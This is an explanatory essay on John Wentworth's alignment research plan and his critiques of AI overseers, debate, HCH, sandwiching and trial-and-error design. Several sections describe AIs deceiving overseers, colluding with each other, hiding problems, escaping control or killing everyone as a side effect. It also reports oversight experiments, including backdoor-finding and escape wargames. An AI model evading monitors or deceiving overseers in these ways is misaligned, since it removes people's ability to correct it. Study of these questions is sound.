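# John Wentworth's critiques of other AI alignment strategies

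## The plan Wentworth was defending, 2021 to 2025

John Wentworth is an independent AI alignment researcher who publishes mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the field's informal debate. He is known for his theory of "natural abstraction", which he discussed at length in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He is also known for a series of blunt essays from 2022 and early 2023 in which he argued that the popular strategies for aligning AI would fail.

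Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want, even when it is more capable than they are. The debate mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can do, and the systems beyond it. Interpretability means finding out what a trained neural network is computing by examining its internals. Training produces a mass of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so good behaviour in tests does not reveal what those numbers do. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. If a corrigible system turns out to have slightly wrong goals, its builders can still fix them.

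### The Plan

Wentworth set out his own programme in December 2021 in *The Plan*, a list of questions and answers. Step 1 was to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency". Step 2 was what he called ambitious value learning, which meant building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. Steps 3 and 4 were a joke (an ellipsis, then "profit!"). All of this had to happen before AGI killed everyone. He gave the plan better than even odds of working in time, and his median guess was 10 to 15 years until AGI.

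Wentworth thought alignment researchers were confused in the sense that they had answers about which subproblems matter, which approximations hold and what they can safely ignore, but few that would hold up outside the cases they had looked at. Engineers who launch satellites, by contrast, expect their answers to carry over to the next mission. His examples are basic questions: whether an E. coli bacterium is an agent and has anything like a goal, what kind of mathematical object human values are, and what it means for one agent to try to help another that sees the world quite differently. The essay *We are confused about agency* disputes the diagnosis. It takes the word "confused" to imply that researchers lack even the concepts they need to start, and puts about 65 per cent on that being simply incorrect.

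Wentworth expected readers to object that engineers rarely wait for a finished theory. He replied that trial and error helps only when you can recognise an improvement, and that no reasonable amount of work on a glider's range will get it to the moon. He compared alignment to the move from medieval castles to skyscrapers, which depended on advances in metallurgy and structural theory. Most of the testing was done on beams and columns, and very little on taller towers. He wanted experiments aimed at understanding, and he wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that could reliably measure high-level concepts in any system.

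He also had to explain why he expected to make faster progress than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that had worked longest on the theory of agents and had advanced slowly. He said MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with guaranteed properties, and had often modelled agents as systems that prove theorems about their successors. Wentworth proposed to study agents in general, so that he could check his mathematics against bacteria, markets and trained networks.

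As a fallback, if AGI was 18 to 24 months away, Wentworth planned to stop working on the foundations and assemble the best system he could with what was understood by then. Until that point, he expected even partial progress on the foundations to be worth far more than the same effort spent on anything else. Much of the case for the plan rests on this comparison, which he offered as a judgement without an estimate to support it.

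### Natural abstraction

Wentworth began with abstraction because he kept running into it while working on other questions. To ask whether a network contains an agent, or a concept of a tree, you first need to know what counts as a thing. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he split his hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it, and these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

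Wentworth's 2025 update of *The Plan* used a gas as an example, and air in a sealed jar is a similar everyday case. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds. An observer who starts with even a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about any individual molecule, but can still know the total energy (which we experience as temperature), the number of molecules and the volume of the jar. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up predicting the air from those few quantities, because the collisions make all other information useless for prediction.

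By 2023 he had a mathematical definition of such summaries, which he called natural latents, and he was working on them with a collaborator, David Lorell. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a candidate summary Λ. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

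If X₁ and X₂ are well-separated samples of the air in the jar, you can work out the temperature from either one. Once you know the temperature, the details of the first sample do not help you predict the second.

Wentworth hopes that trees, cars and people are natural in the same sense, and that an AI trained on our world will therefore hold concepts that match ours. But showing that temperature is a natural concept is far from showing that human values are. A commenter on the 2025 update accepted that natural abstractions exist but argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that holds them, so an AI built differently might find them unnatural. The gas example doesn't address this objection, because it works precisely by leaving out the observer.

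In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth described what success would look like. He hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that structures inside any system shaped by training or evolution tend to correspond to the natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers could then build an instrument, the "pragmascope", by training a network on some environment, examining the internal structures that the theorem identifies, and translating them into a form people can read.

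Wentworth needed the translation to hold approximately in every situation, but not exactly. Suppose a stated objective differs from what you really want by at most ε in every situation. The option that scores best on the stated objective then falls short of the true best by at most 2ε, since the objective can overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best one by ε. The result can be much worse if the match breaks down completely in some region and the optimiser selects an option there. In one of his examples, an engineer ensures that a device's stray radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, but an eavesdropper can still extract information through more complicated statistics. If the engineer had ensured zero mutual information instead, the eavesdropper could not have extracted any information by any method. Wentworth wanted definitions as robust as mutual information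 for concepts such as agent and value.

### Retargeting the search

In August 2022 Wentworth published *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, the most concrete account of how such understanding could align an AI. He complained that other researchers described elaborate training schemes and then added that everything would work better with good interpretability tools. He thought such tools would make the schemes unnecessary.

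The procedure has three steps. The first is to find the network's internal concept for the intended target, such as human values, corrigibility or the user's intention. The second is to find the network's general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and works out how to reach it. The third is to rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to achieve the concept from the first step.

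The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the network contains a usable concept of the target. The second is that training produces a search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth took this idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on how a trained system can come to run its own optimisation process. He replied that if either assumption fails, many rival schemes are in trouble too, and that without such a search process the AI might not be very dangerous anyway, though this last claim is a conjecture.

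Researchers often divide alignment into an outer problem, choosing the right target, and an inner problem, making sure the system pursues it. Wentworth claimed that retargeting removes the inner problem completely. He acknowledged that it leaves the outer problem unsolved, and said he would not want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expected that builders would have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, before a partly formed search process could develop a different goal.

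Commenters on the 2025 update disagreed about the second assumption. One argued that values are spread messily across a whole mind. A small edit might make a person work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but it could not hold them to a new purpose for fifty years, because their old habits, drives and principles would soon reassert themselves. Another pointed out that people can readily plan for goals they do not have, almost as well as for their own, which suggests that the planning machinery is fairly separate from the goals. Both observations seem right, and they are compatible because the second shows that a mind can take on a goal briefly, while retargeting requires the goal to last.

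### What changed from year to year

Wentworth's yearly updates changed the plan's alignment target and later his estimate of the odds of success, but abstraction remained the first priority. In *The Plan* (2022) he stopped treating human values as the main early target. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had helped persuade him that corrigibility might be a coherent concept after all, and he now wanted to find out which targets a network's own concepts can express. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slower, which he saw as a possible sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of on-off cells, basically failed, though a more limited calculation in an image-generating network went well. The 2023 version centred on interpretability and retargeting, and reported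 natural latents as the year's clearest progress. Wentworth and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. It worked poorly, they learned little from it, and they came to consider it a major mistake. By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared set of questions and tools, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 per cent. The 2025 update describes a plan little changed, with natural latents as a first "foothold" and the next one still to be found.

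Wentworth's progress has been slower than he had hoped. In December 2021 he expected to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate within about six months, but four years later he was still looking for the next piece of theory. One commenter on the 2025 update thought the work amounted to understanding some toy cases a bit better. Another, who ranked Wentworth among the best writers on the philosophy of alignment, was unsure whether his mathematics was significantly useful.

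### "There's no plan"

Wentworth wrote his critiques in a community where complaints about the lack of any plan were common. The best-known is near the end of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe. Point 42 begins "There's no plan." Yudkowsky wrote that a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier, and that every candidate he had seen failed as soon as he pointed out its flaws. He also accused most people in the field of choosing problems on which they could appear to succeed.

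In what is evidently his reply under the list, Wentworth agreed with most of it and described how he thought the bad proposals came about. Someone has a neat idea, then thinks up conditions under which it might work, or at least would not fail in any way they know to look for. They then either declare that nobody knows whether those conditions hold, without seriously checking, or look only for evidence that they do. Nobody tries to break the idea at any stage. Wentworth said he had not written such a list himself because it would take a month, and half a year later people would have a new set of bad ideas.

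Over the following months he wrote a good part of it anyway, in pieces:

- June 2022: "Godzilla Strategies", against using AIs to keep other AIs in check.
- August 2022: an essay against splitting alignment into small problems for separate workers, and another on why safe parts need not make a safe whole.
- 12 August 2022: *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, on dangers that an overseer will not find by watching for deception.
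- 17 August 2022: "Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close", on training AIs to imitate people.
- August 2022: "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails", against relying on trial and error.
- 9 September 2022: *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, on newcomers' first proposals, many of which involve training an AI to help align AI.
- Early 2023: "Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?", against leaving the research to the machines.

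Wentworth called several of these critiques uncharitable rants, meant to convey his intuitions rather than his considered view. In the comments on *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, he described his posts from the past month or two as "of frankly mediocre quality by my usual standards". He explained that he had previously avoided writing about other people's strategies and was now getting a lot of it down very quickly. In the 2022 update, he classed such writing as introductory material that lacked good sources elsewhere.

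He still stood by the conclusions. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he referred readers to the same essays for why the usual ideas "will predictably fail", and predicted that anyone who favoured one of those ideas would eventually come round. Some loose wording in the essays is forgivable, but the main claims should still meet a normal standard because his own programme relies on them.

Wentworth's defence of his plan depends on his critiques of other strategies because it is an argument by elimination. Foundational research is slow and may produce nothing usable before AGI arrives. If AI overseers, divided labour or trial and error could do the job sooner, few people would choose to wait for a theory of abstraction. If all the faster routes fail, the slow work is worth doing. Others agreed that good plans were scarce but did not draw Wentworth's conclusion. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI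 alignment* (2023) found very little research that both addressed the core difficulties and came with a plan for solving them within five years, and it was also sceptical of highly mathematical work. *Seth Herd's Shortform* said the field had fairly complete plans for interpretability and for controlling AIs, but that these could only support a plan for alignment, not replace one.

An argument of this kind has to rule out every rival strategy, but Wentworth left one open. In the original *Plan*, he wrote that having AIs simulate human researchers working on alignment for a very long time would be an easier strategy, and that he knew of no flaw in it that would probably be fatal. He declined to pursue it mainly because he did not expect machine learning to imitate people accurately enough before it was too late, but he was glad that others were trying.

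He also had an argument that does not depend on the rival strategies failing. He called abstraction a "robust bottleneck", a problem that stands in the way of many approaches, so work on it should be useful even if his own plan is wrong. As evidence, he could point to 2022, when he changed his alignment target but his day-to-day research stayed the same. A true bottleneck would explain that, but so would attachment to the problem he was already working on.

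## June to August 2022: against AI overseers and against splitting the problem up

Wentworth first argued against using AI systems to keep other AI systems in check, and then against schemes that divide a hard problem among many limited workers. Both approaches are meant to produce work that nobody could do or check alone, and neither requires a finished theory of what happens inside an AI.

### "Godzilla Strategies"

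The title of Wentworth's June 2022 essay comes from a joke about computer hardware. In *The Slow Winter*, the computer scientist James Mickens (2013) imagined a chip designer whose parts fail more often as they shrink, and who hopes software will detect the errors and redo the calculations. Mickens thought software barely worked even on good hardware, so he compared this to asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla, which he said would not raise property values in Tokyo.

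Wentworth applied the joke to proposals in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate each other, or a roughly aligned AI helps build the next one. Researchers had already discussed particular ways these proposals could fail, such as one AI becoming much stronger than the other or the two striking a deal. Wentworth worried that such lists mislead people into thinking a scheme will work once its designers have dealt with every item. He asked readers to imagine being the mayor of Tokyo, whose advisers present a plan full of clever safeguards. He argued that the mayor should refuse the plan even if he can't find a flaw in it.

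His reasoning starts from unknown unknowns, the problems that nobody has thought of and so nobody has guarded against. He took it as certain that any real plan will meet some. A brittle plan is one that a single such problem can ruin, and he argued that all three proposals are brittle because people could not recover from an error:

- With an overseer, people rely on the AI because they cannot notice the relevant problems themselves. If the overseer misses one, they will miss it too.
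- In a debate, people rely on the two AIs to find the flaws in each other's plans.
- When one AI builds the next, its makers have no better way to detect misalignment in the new system. If they had one, they would already have used it on the old system.

Surprises threaten every plan, including Wentworth's own, so his argument depends mostly on the claim about recovery. One commenter objected that the same argument would apply to any aeroplane, since it might always fall out of the sky. Wentworth replied that some ways of handling Godzilla are less brittle than others. If you knew in detail what enrages Godzilla, what sends him to sleep and how tests on small lizards carry over to him, you would have several things to fall back on. Wentworth's own research was meant to supply that kind of knowledge. But he overstated the point about recovery, because an overseer's mistake is final only if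 it does its damage at once or if no second check could catch it later.

Several commenters pointed out that engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. In the simplest version, a computer stores three copies of the data and uses the majority value, so one corrupted copy does no harm. Wentworth answered that these methods rest on information theory, which describes exactly how data gets corrupted and how much redundancy will fix it. He would be far more optimistic if alignment had an equivalent, such as a scheme that provably caught two errors and corrected one with little overhead. Another commenter added that reliability engineering assumes failures are random and mostly independent, but an AI working against its overseer would not fail at random.

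How much protection many safeguards give also depends on whether they fail independently. One commenter imagined hundreds or thousands of poor safeguards, each working only in a small fraction of cases. For example, if ten safeguards each fail half the time, and do so independently, all ten fail together about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.5 to the power of 10). If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a shared cause defeating them all, the chance of total failure rises to about 10 per cent, and adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring it below that.

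Later measurements suggest that AI systems do share many of their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from three companies' models and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. More capable models also make more similar mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). These findings come from forecasts and test questions, and failures to catch a misbehaving AI may not overlap to the same degree. The findings are still a good reason not to multiply failure rates as if each AI safeguard were independent.

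Wentworth replied that with good enough interpretability tools, builders could probably drop the second AI, a point that anticipated his later case for retargeting the search. He also noted that an extra safeguard helps only if it cannot raise the chance of failure, and that a second AI makes the whole system more complicated.

Another reply was an analogy with politics and economics. Customers do better when companies compete, voters do better when politicians have rivals, and small states get better treatment when several great powers want their support. On this view, when AIs compete, people would hold something valuable that they could use to help the more helpful AI win. Wentworth thought people would matter to such AIs about as much as a fly matters to Godzilla. He expected this from roughly human-level AI onwards, because an AI that can easily copy itself has great advantages in scale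 and coordination. Another commenter pointed out that competition among the powerful helps the weak only when the weak can really choose between them. The disagreement seems to be about whether people would have that choice.

The most developed alternative replaced the two monsters with a long chain. It starts with an ordinary Tokyo policeman, whom people understand and can talk to. He oversees a slightly more capable policeman, who oversees the next, and so on. If one of them cannot see how to keep the next under control, he can warn everybody to stop there. Wentworth said this took a bad plan and added a hundred levels of recursion to make sure something went wrong. If, for illustration, each of 100 links holds with 99 per cent reliability, the whole chain holds only about 37 per cent of the time. The proponent answered that there could be many interlinked chains, so that the system could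 survive single failures. In the same illustration, giving each link two overseers, either of whom is enough, raises the chain's reliability to about 99 per cent, but only if the two overseers are independent.

In the comments, Wentworth settled on a narrower claim than his essay suggests. He objected mostly to plans that rely mainly on one AI to save people from another, and he allowed that builders could add such a mechanism to a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment by other means. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much AI oversight might add to a plan that is only partly sound.

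### Problem factorization

Wentworth's "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" argues against splitting a hard problem into pieces small enough for limited, checkable workers to solve separately. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, proposed the best-known version of this idea, HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has only a short time to answer a question but can pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who also have little time and can pass on smaller subquestions, and so on without limit. In practice, an AI trained to imitate human answers would play every part. Developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what a person does in ten years, so the hope is to build a very capable system out of short pieces of trustworthy human thought.

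Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, has a similar purpose. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The full argument may be too long for the judge to check, but each debater can point the judge to the exact step where the other's argument is wrong.

Wentworth called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and debate "the Extremely Long Jury Trial". He thought neither bureaucracies nor jury trials had a good enough record for anyone to want an infinite version. In his experience, anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work.

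He also pointed to an experiment by Ought, a research organisation studying whether people could solve problems this way. Wentworth described it from memory and guessed that each person had five minutes. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the actual design in *Solving math problems by relay*. Between September and November 2018, volunteers worked on programming puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone new. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A typical problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes.

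Ought recruited 103 programmers, who started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same participant made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

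These results are weaker evidence than Wentworth made them sound. The 48 hours average 72 minutes per problem, which is no more than one person might have needed. This means many of the relays stopped early. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient", and noted that they had made no rigorous comparison. The players also worked in a line, while HCH is a tree in which each worker gets a separate subquestion. Wentworth had heard from a participant that progress was mostly not cumulative and that one person would eventually ignore the notes and solve the problem alone, but on one puzzle players built quickly on each other's work and reached the answer.

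A commenter offered large companies as a counterexample, since they divide up work and earn a lot of money. Wentworth agreed that many problems can be split, as assembly lines show, but said the question was whether alignment contains even one subproblem that people cannot split without missing something crucial. This is hard for his critics to answer, because a single such subproblem would defeat a scheme in which every worker has ten minutes. It would be less of an obstacle if each worker had a month.

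### Would identical copies do better?

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, both doubted that the faults of human organisations would carry over to HCH. Dai argued that nearly all economic theories of why organisations waste effort assume that their members want different things. Copies of one well-meaning person would share the same goals, and they could devote almost unlimited free labour to coordination.

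Wentworth replied that organisations also have to move information around, which is hard even when everybody shares a goal. Prices are useful partly because they show what something costs the other person. Another commenter gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that each person would estimate the infection risk of their own activities and pay the house in proportion. Wentworth had seen similar coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who were mostly on the same side.

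Dai answered that the amount of work need not matter if labour is free, and asked why good intentions and endless labour would still not be enough. Wentworth's best answer was about which messages reach the top of the tree. A worker deep in the tree might ignore its task and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive enough, the workers at each level pass it up, whether or not it is true. A vast tree produces a vast number of messages, and the ones that reach the top are those best at getting passed on, even if no worker means any harm.

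Shah mainly argued that good procedures would take less training with AI, because a human organisation has to train every employee, while copies of one AI need to learn a procedure only once. Wentworth accepted this and said that, if the case for HCH rested on it, people should be testing it now. Shah also argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of this process approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, far larger than any human one. Wentworth was less impressed by this, saying that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow. Shah had predicted before anyone played the relay game that it would go badly, but he still expected a team of Rohins to do far better than one Rohin. Wentworth thought a group of Johns would do fine, mainly because they would not use very many Johns. He didn't fully trust this intuition, because most people probably believe that an organisation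 of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence for the worry about selection. In the study, panels of AI judges discussed a question before answering. On panels of similar judges, minorities that started with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. A panel of three to seven judges is very different from an HCH tree, but the result suggests that identical workers can spread an error even when none of them has a reason to deceive.

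### Sandwiching and the lawyer

Wentworth liked another test, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching". A non-expert works with a model that has more knowledge of the subject, and together they try to match the work of human experts. The experimenters use the experts' answers only for scoring. Cotra thought the outcome was an open question, while Wentworth thought it was already known from everyday business. A business owner knows what they want from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. He expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the pair, and said that people had failed to find a general solution to this problem despite centuries of strong financial reasons to look for one.

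One commenter objected that the difficulty might come from slow communication between two human brains, which need not limit an AI in the same way. In chess and Go, human-computer teams for a time played better than either alone, but later the humans only made the teams worse. Chess doesn't require finding out what somebody else wants, though, so the objection is stronger for the lawyer's expertise than for the owner's wishes, which were the harder part of Wentworth's example.

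*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early experiment with the same limitation. Participants answered hard questions by talking to a language model, and the paper reports that this worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". The questions had correct answers, so nobody had to explain a private wish. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a set-up closer to the lawyer and the owner, in which someone who cannot judge a complete software system tries to get a model to build what they have in mind.

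### Safe parts and safe wholes

In his August 2022 essay "Interpretability/Tool-ness/Alignment/Corrigibility are not Composable", Wentworth gave a more general reason to distrust small pieces. A property is composable if a system built from parts that have it must have it too. Wentworth understands how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, and how to write the code that trains a neural network, but he doesn't understand what a trained network is doing. Interpretability is therefore not composable. Being a mere tool isn't composable either, because a transistor doesn't plan or deceive, but if AI agents are possible, people can build them from transistors.

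He made an exception for organisations of aligned agents. Members who can predict how the whole organisation will behave, and who want it to behave well, can choose their actions accordingly. The workers in HCH have too little time and information to do this. Watching each of them would help about as little as watching every logic gate in a computer running a malicious program, since each gate would work correctly.

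Critics replied that nobody claims the property carries over automatically. Engineers choose arrangements that preserve it, as in the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code that people can still follow. Similarly, the sum of two primes may be prime (2 + 3) or not (3 + 5), so anyone who wants a prime has to choose the numbers and check the result. Wentworth's transistor example proves that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but proving that a safe whole is impossible would require showing that every way of combining the parts fails. The two sides agreed that combining the parts is the central problem, though Wentworth saw it as an open research question and one critic saw it as mostly engineering. That critic's main worry was that a powerful system nobody understands might be much easier to build.

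They also disagreed about language, which the workers in HCH would use to communicate. Wentworth thought it conveyed meaning so poorly that he had never imagined anyone relying on it. He said that two people rarely disagree about what a tree is, but clients constantly fail to tell a seller what they want. This was one reason he was unsure whether human values are a natural abstraction, so the objection also counts against his own plan.

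He returned to the subject in late 2025, in an imaginary dialogue about designing networks to be interpretable from the start. He argued that designers who do this are guessing how the world divides into concepts, like someone who draws a map of New York without looking at the city. When they guess wrong, they see only a mess, which tells them little about how to improve the guess. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) had recently described one such attempt. The team trained models with few active connections and could then trace some behaviours to individual neurons, as leogao (2025) explained in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

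Wentworth said the dialogue was an old draft and not aimed at that work. A member of the team replied that sparsity was a crude guess, yet each added constraint had made the circuits simpler, which would be surprising if designers had to get nearly everything right before making any progress. Another commenter said the method needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing for training, which the team member thought they could cut considerably. The work is good evidence against the strongest version of Wentworth's claim, though a method that needs that much extra computing is of little use for the most capable models.

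### Debate and oversight in experiments

Debate experiments have had mixed results. As Carro and colleagues summarise them, short debates in 2022 did not help judges answer questions about a text. Debate did better in later studies where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly. In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not improve it. Weaker AI judges gained little in most settings, and some did worse.

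Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems, with a critic free to agree or object. Adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two, compared with hearing only from the model that gave the answer. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two AIs worked through their disagreement together. With the weakest judge, this beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average, but with stronger judges it did slightly worse. It would also give little protection if both AIs were wrong in the same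 way.

The closest test of the chain of policemen comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. There, a player who is 400 points weaker expects to win about one game in eleven. From the results they estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game:

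| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden enemy) | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame about an AI's escape | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would get 50 per cent in the debate game. The estimates fall further for stronger opponents. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances together, as in the 100-link example. The games are simplified and the researchers told the models to misbehave, so the figures are not forecasts for real systems. They do support Wentworth's view that AI oversight is too unreliable to be the main source of safety, but they don't test his argument from unknown unknowns, because the researchers had specified the games' dangers in advance.

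## August 2022: against relying on trial and error

Two of Wentworth's other essays from August 2022 were about dangers that nobody is looking for, unlike the oversight games, where the overseers knew what they had to catch. On 12 August he wrote about people who watch an AI's thoughts for signs of deception. On 30 August he wrote about what he called the iterative design loop, the usual engineering practice of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and repeating.

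### Harm without deception

In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, Wentworth argued that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, without ever thinking about killing or deceiving anybody. He was disputing an assumption behind many safety proposals, that a dangerous AI would have to plot against people and so good enough interpretability tools could catch it. His example was the Hawaii chaff flower, which he said died out because people were building nearby and gave the plant no thought. He guessed that more than 99 per cent of the extinctions people cause happen in roughly this way. An AI might likewise remove the oxygen from the air to stop machinery rusting. An overseer reading the AI's thoughts would find no plot, and would have to work out the effects of a very complicated plan unaided.

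Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, thought an AI like this was much less likely to seize power. He argued that people would be trying to notice if an AI gained power they had not meant to give it. If they failed, the obvious explanation would be that the AI had stopped them, which it could do only by thinking about what they would notice. He suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether it was misaligned and whether people would be happy with the results of its latest proposal. He expected a capable AI to know the answers well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate.

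Wentworth imagined someone typing these questions into GPT-3, an early language model. The model would produce whatever text usually follows such a question. A researcher with interpretability tools would confirm it was not trying to deceive anyone. The researcher's boss would then trust the answer, although it had nothing to do with whether the AI was aligned. Wentworth expected later systems to fail in the same general way, because nobody knows how to train an AI to treat a question as a query about its own knowledge. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and he thought people would use a good solution if somebody found one.

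Even with a solution, the overseers would have to know what to ask. Asking "Will we be happy with the outcome?" would not reveal an effect that people would hate if they noticed it, but never do. One commenter wondered why an AI that could not answer this question would be able to design a working fusion generator. Another replied that builders can measure whether a generator produces power and train the AI on the result, but they have no such measure of whether people will be happy.

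In a related argument, Rohin Shah said that while an AI runs on computers people can switch off, easy ways of gaining resources, such as asking for them, might reveal that it is misaligned. If it chooses a harder plan that reveals nothing, something must have steered it away from the easy ones, most plausibly the knowledge that people would turn it off. Perhaps the easy plans never occur to it, but then training must have taught it to avoid them, and overseers might notice this during training. Shah was more sympathetic to Wentworth's claim about an AI already loose on the internet.

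They disagreed about whether the AI would have to plan around people. Wentworth compared the AI to himself in a political dispute with a few dozen much less capable opponents. He would find and persuade the one or two officials who mattered, while his opponents organised a small protest he could ignore. He thought even a mildly superhuman AI would be in this position. But Wentworth's protesters can't switch him off, so Shlegeris and Shah have the better case for an AI under close supervision. Their argument is weaker for effects that the overseers would not recognise as harmful, since an AI has no reason to hide those.

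### Five ways for the loop to break

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that people probably survive if they can see problems and keep fixing them. AI therefore kills everyone mostly in worlds where this process fails, and work to reduce the risk should mostly focus on those worlds. Wentworth mentioned two familiar causes of failure: a sudden jump in capabilities that leaves only one try, and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. A commenter pointed out that the underlying problem is irreversible catastrophe. Slower progress allows more tries, but there is still a deadline, and the problem keeps changing as the systems improve. Wentworth agreed, and said he wanted to draw attention to other failures that he considered more robust.

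The most basic is hiding problems. For example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the developers are paid for whatever lowers the count. Wentworth expected an organisation building AGI to see some problems in advance and train them away until it could no longer see them. He accepted that large organisations hide problems all the time without killing everyone, but said this was only because it is hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century abilities. A commenter argued that it is also because a company or government that hides too much usually fails first, and its members move to healthier ones. That protection depends on the failure staying inside one organisation.

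People may also not know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world before anyone thinks to ask whether the design can easily be turned into a bomb. No test of the generator would have led anyone to ask this.

The AI could suggest questions, but its user may be unable to judge the answers. Wentworth imagined a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which involves running water through a heap of dung and mixing the product with coal and brimstone. One AI tells the lord the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, even if the two debate. He could try the recipe, but he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust.

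Other problems take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth argued that only a huge test lasting decades would have shown the harm. A commenter objected that the inventors knew lead was harmful and went ahead for profit. If so, the story is mostly about incentives, and a better example is the damage refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer, which the same commenter mentioned. Consulting experts does not solve the problem either, because someone who cannot recognise a good expert cannot use trial and error to find a better one.

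Wentworth considered the last failure the most fundamental, and took it from a scenario by Paul Christiano called "you get what you measure". You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because you need to understand what he wants and why, and you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing crime. Christiano described a society that gets better and better at meeting such measures, until people are surrounded by convincing reports of success and can no longer change course. Wentworth argued that most engineers know what they want, while in alignment finding that out is a large part of the problem. A critic noted that Christiano thought this danger far less decisive than Wentworth did.

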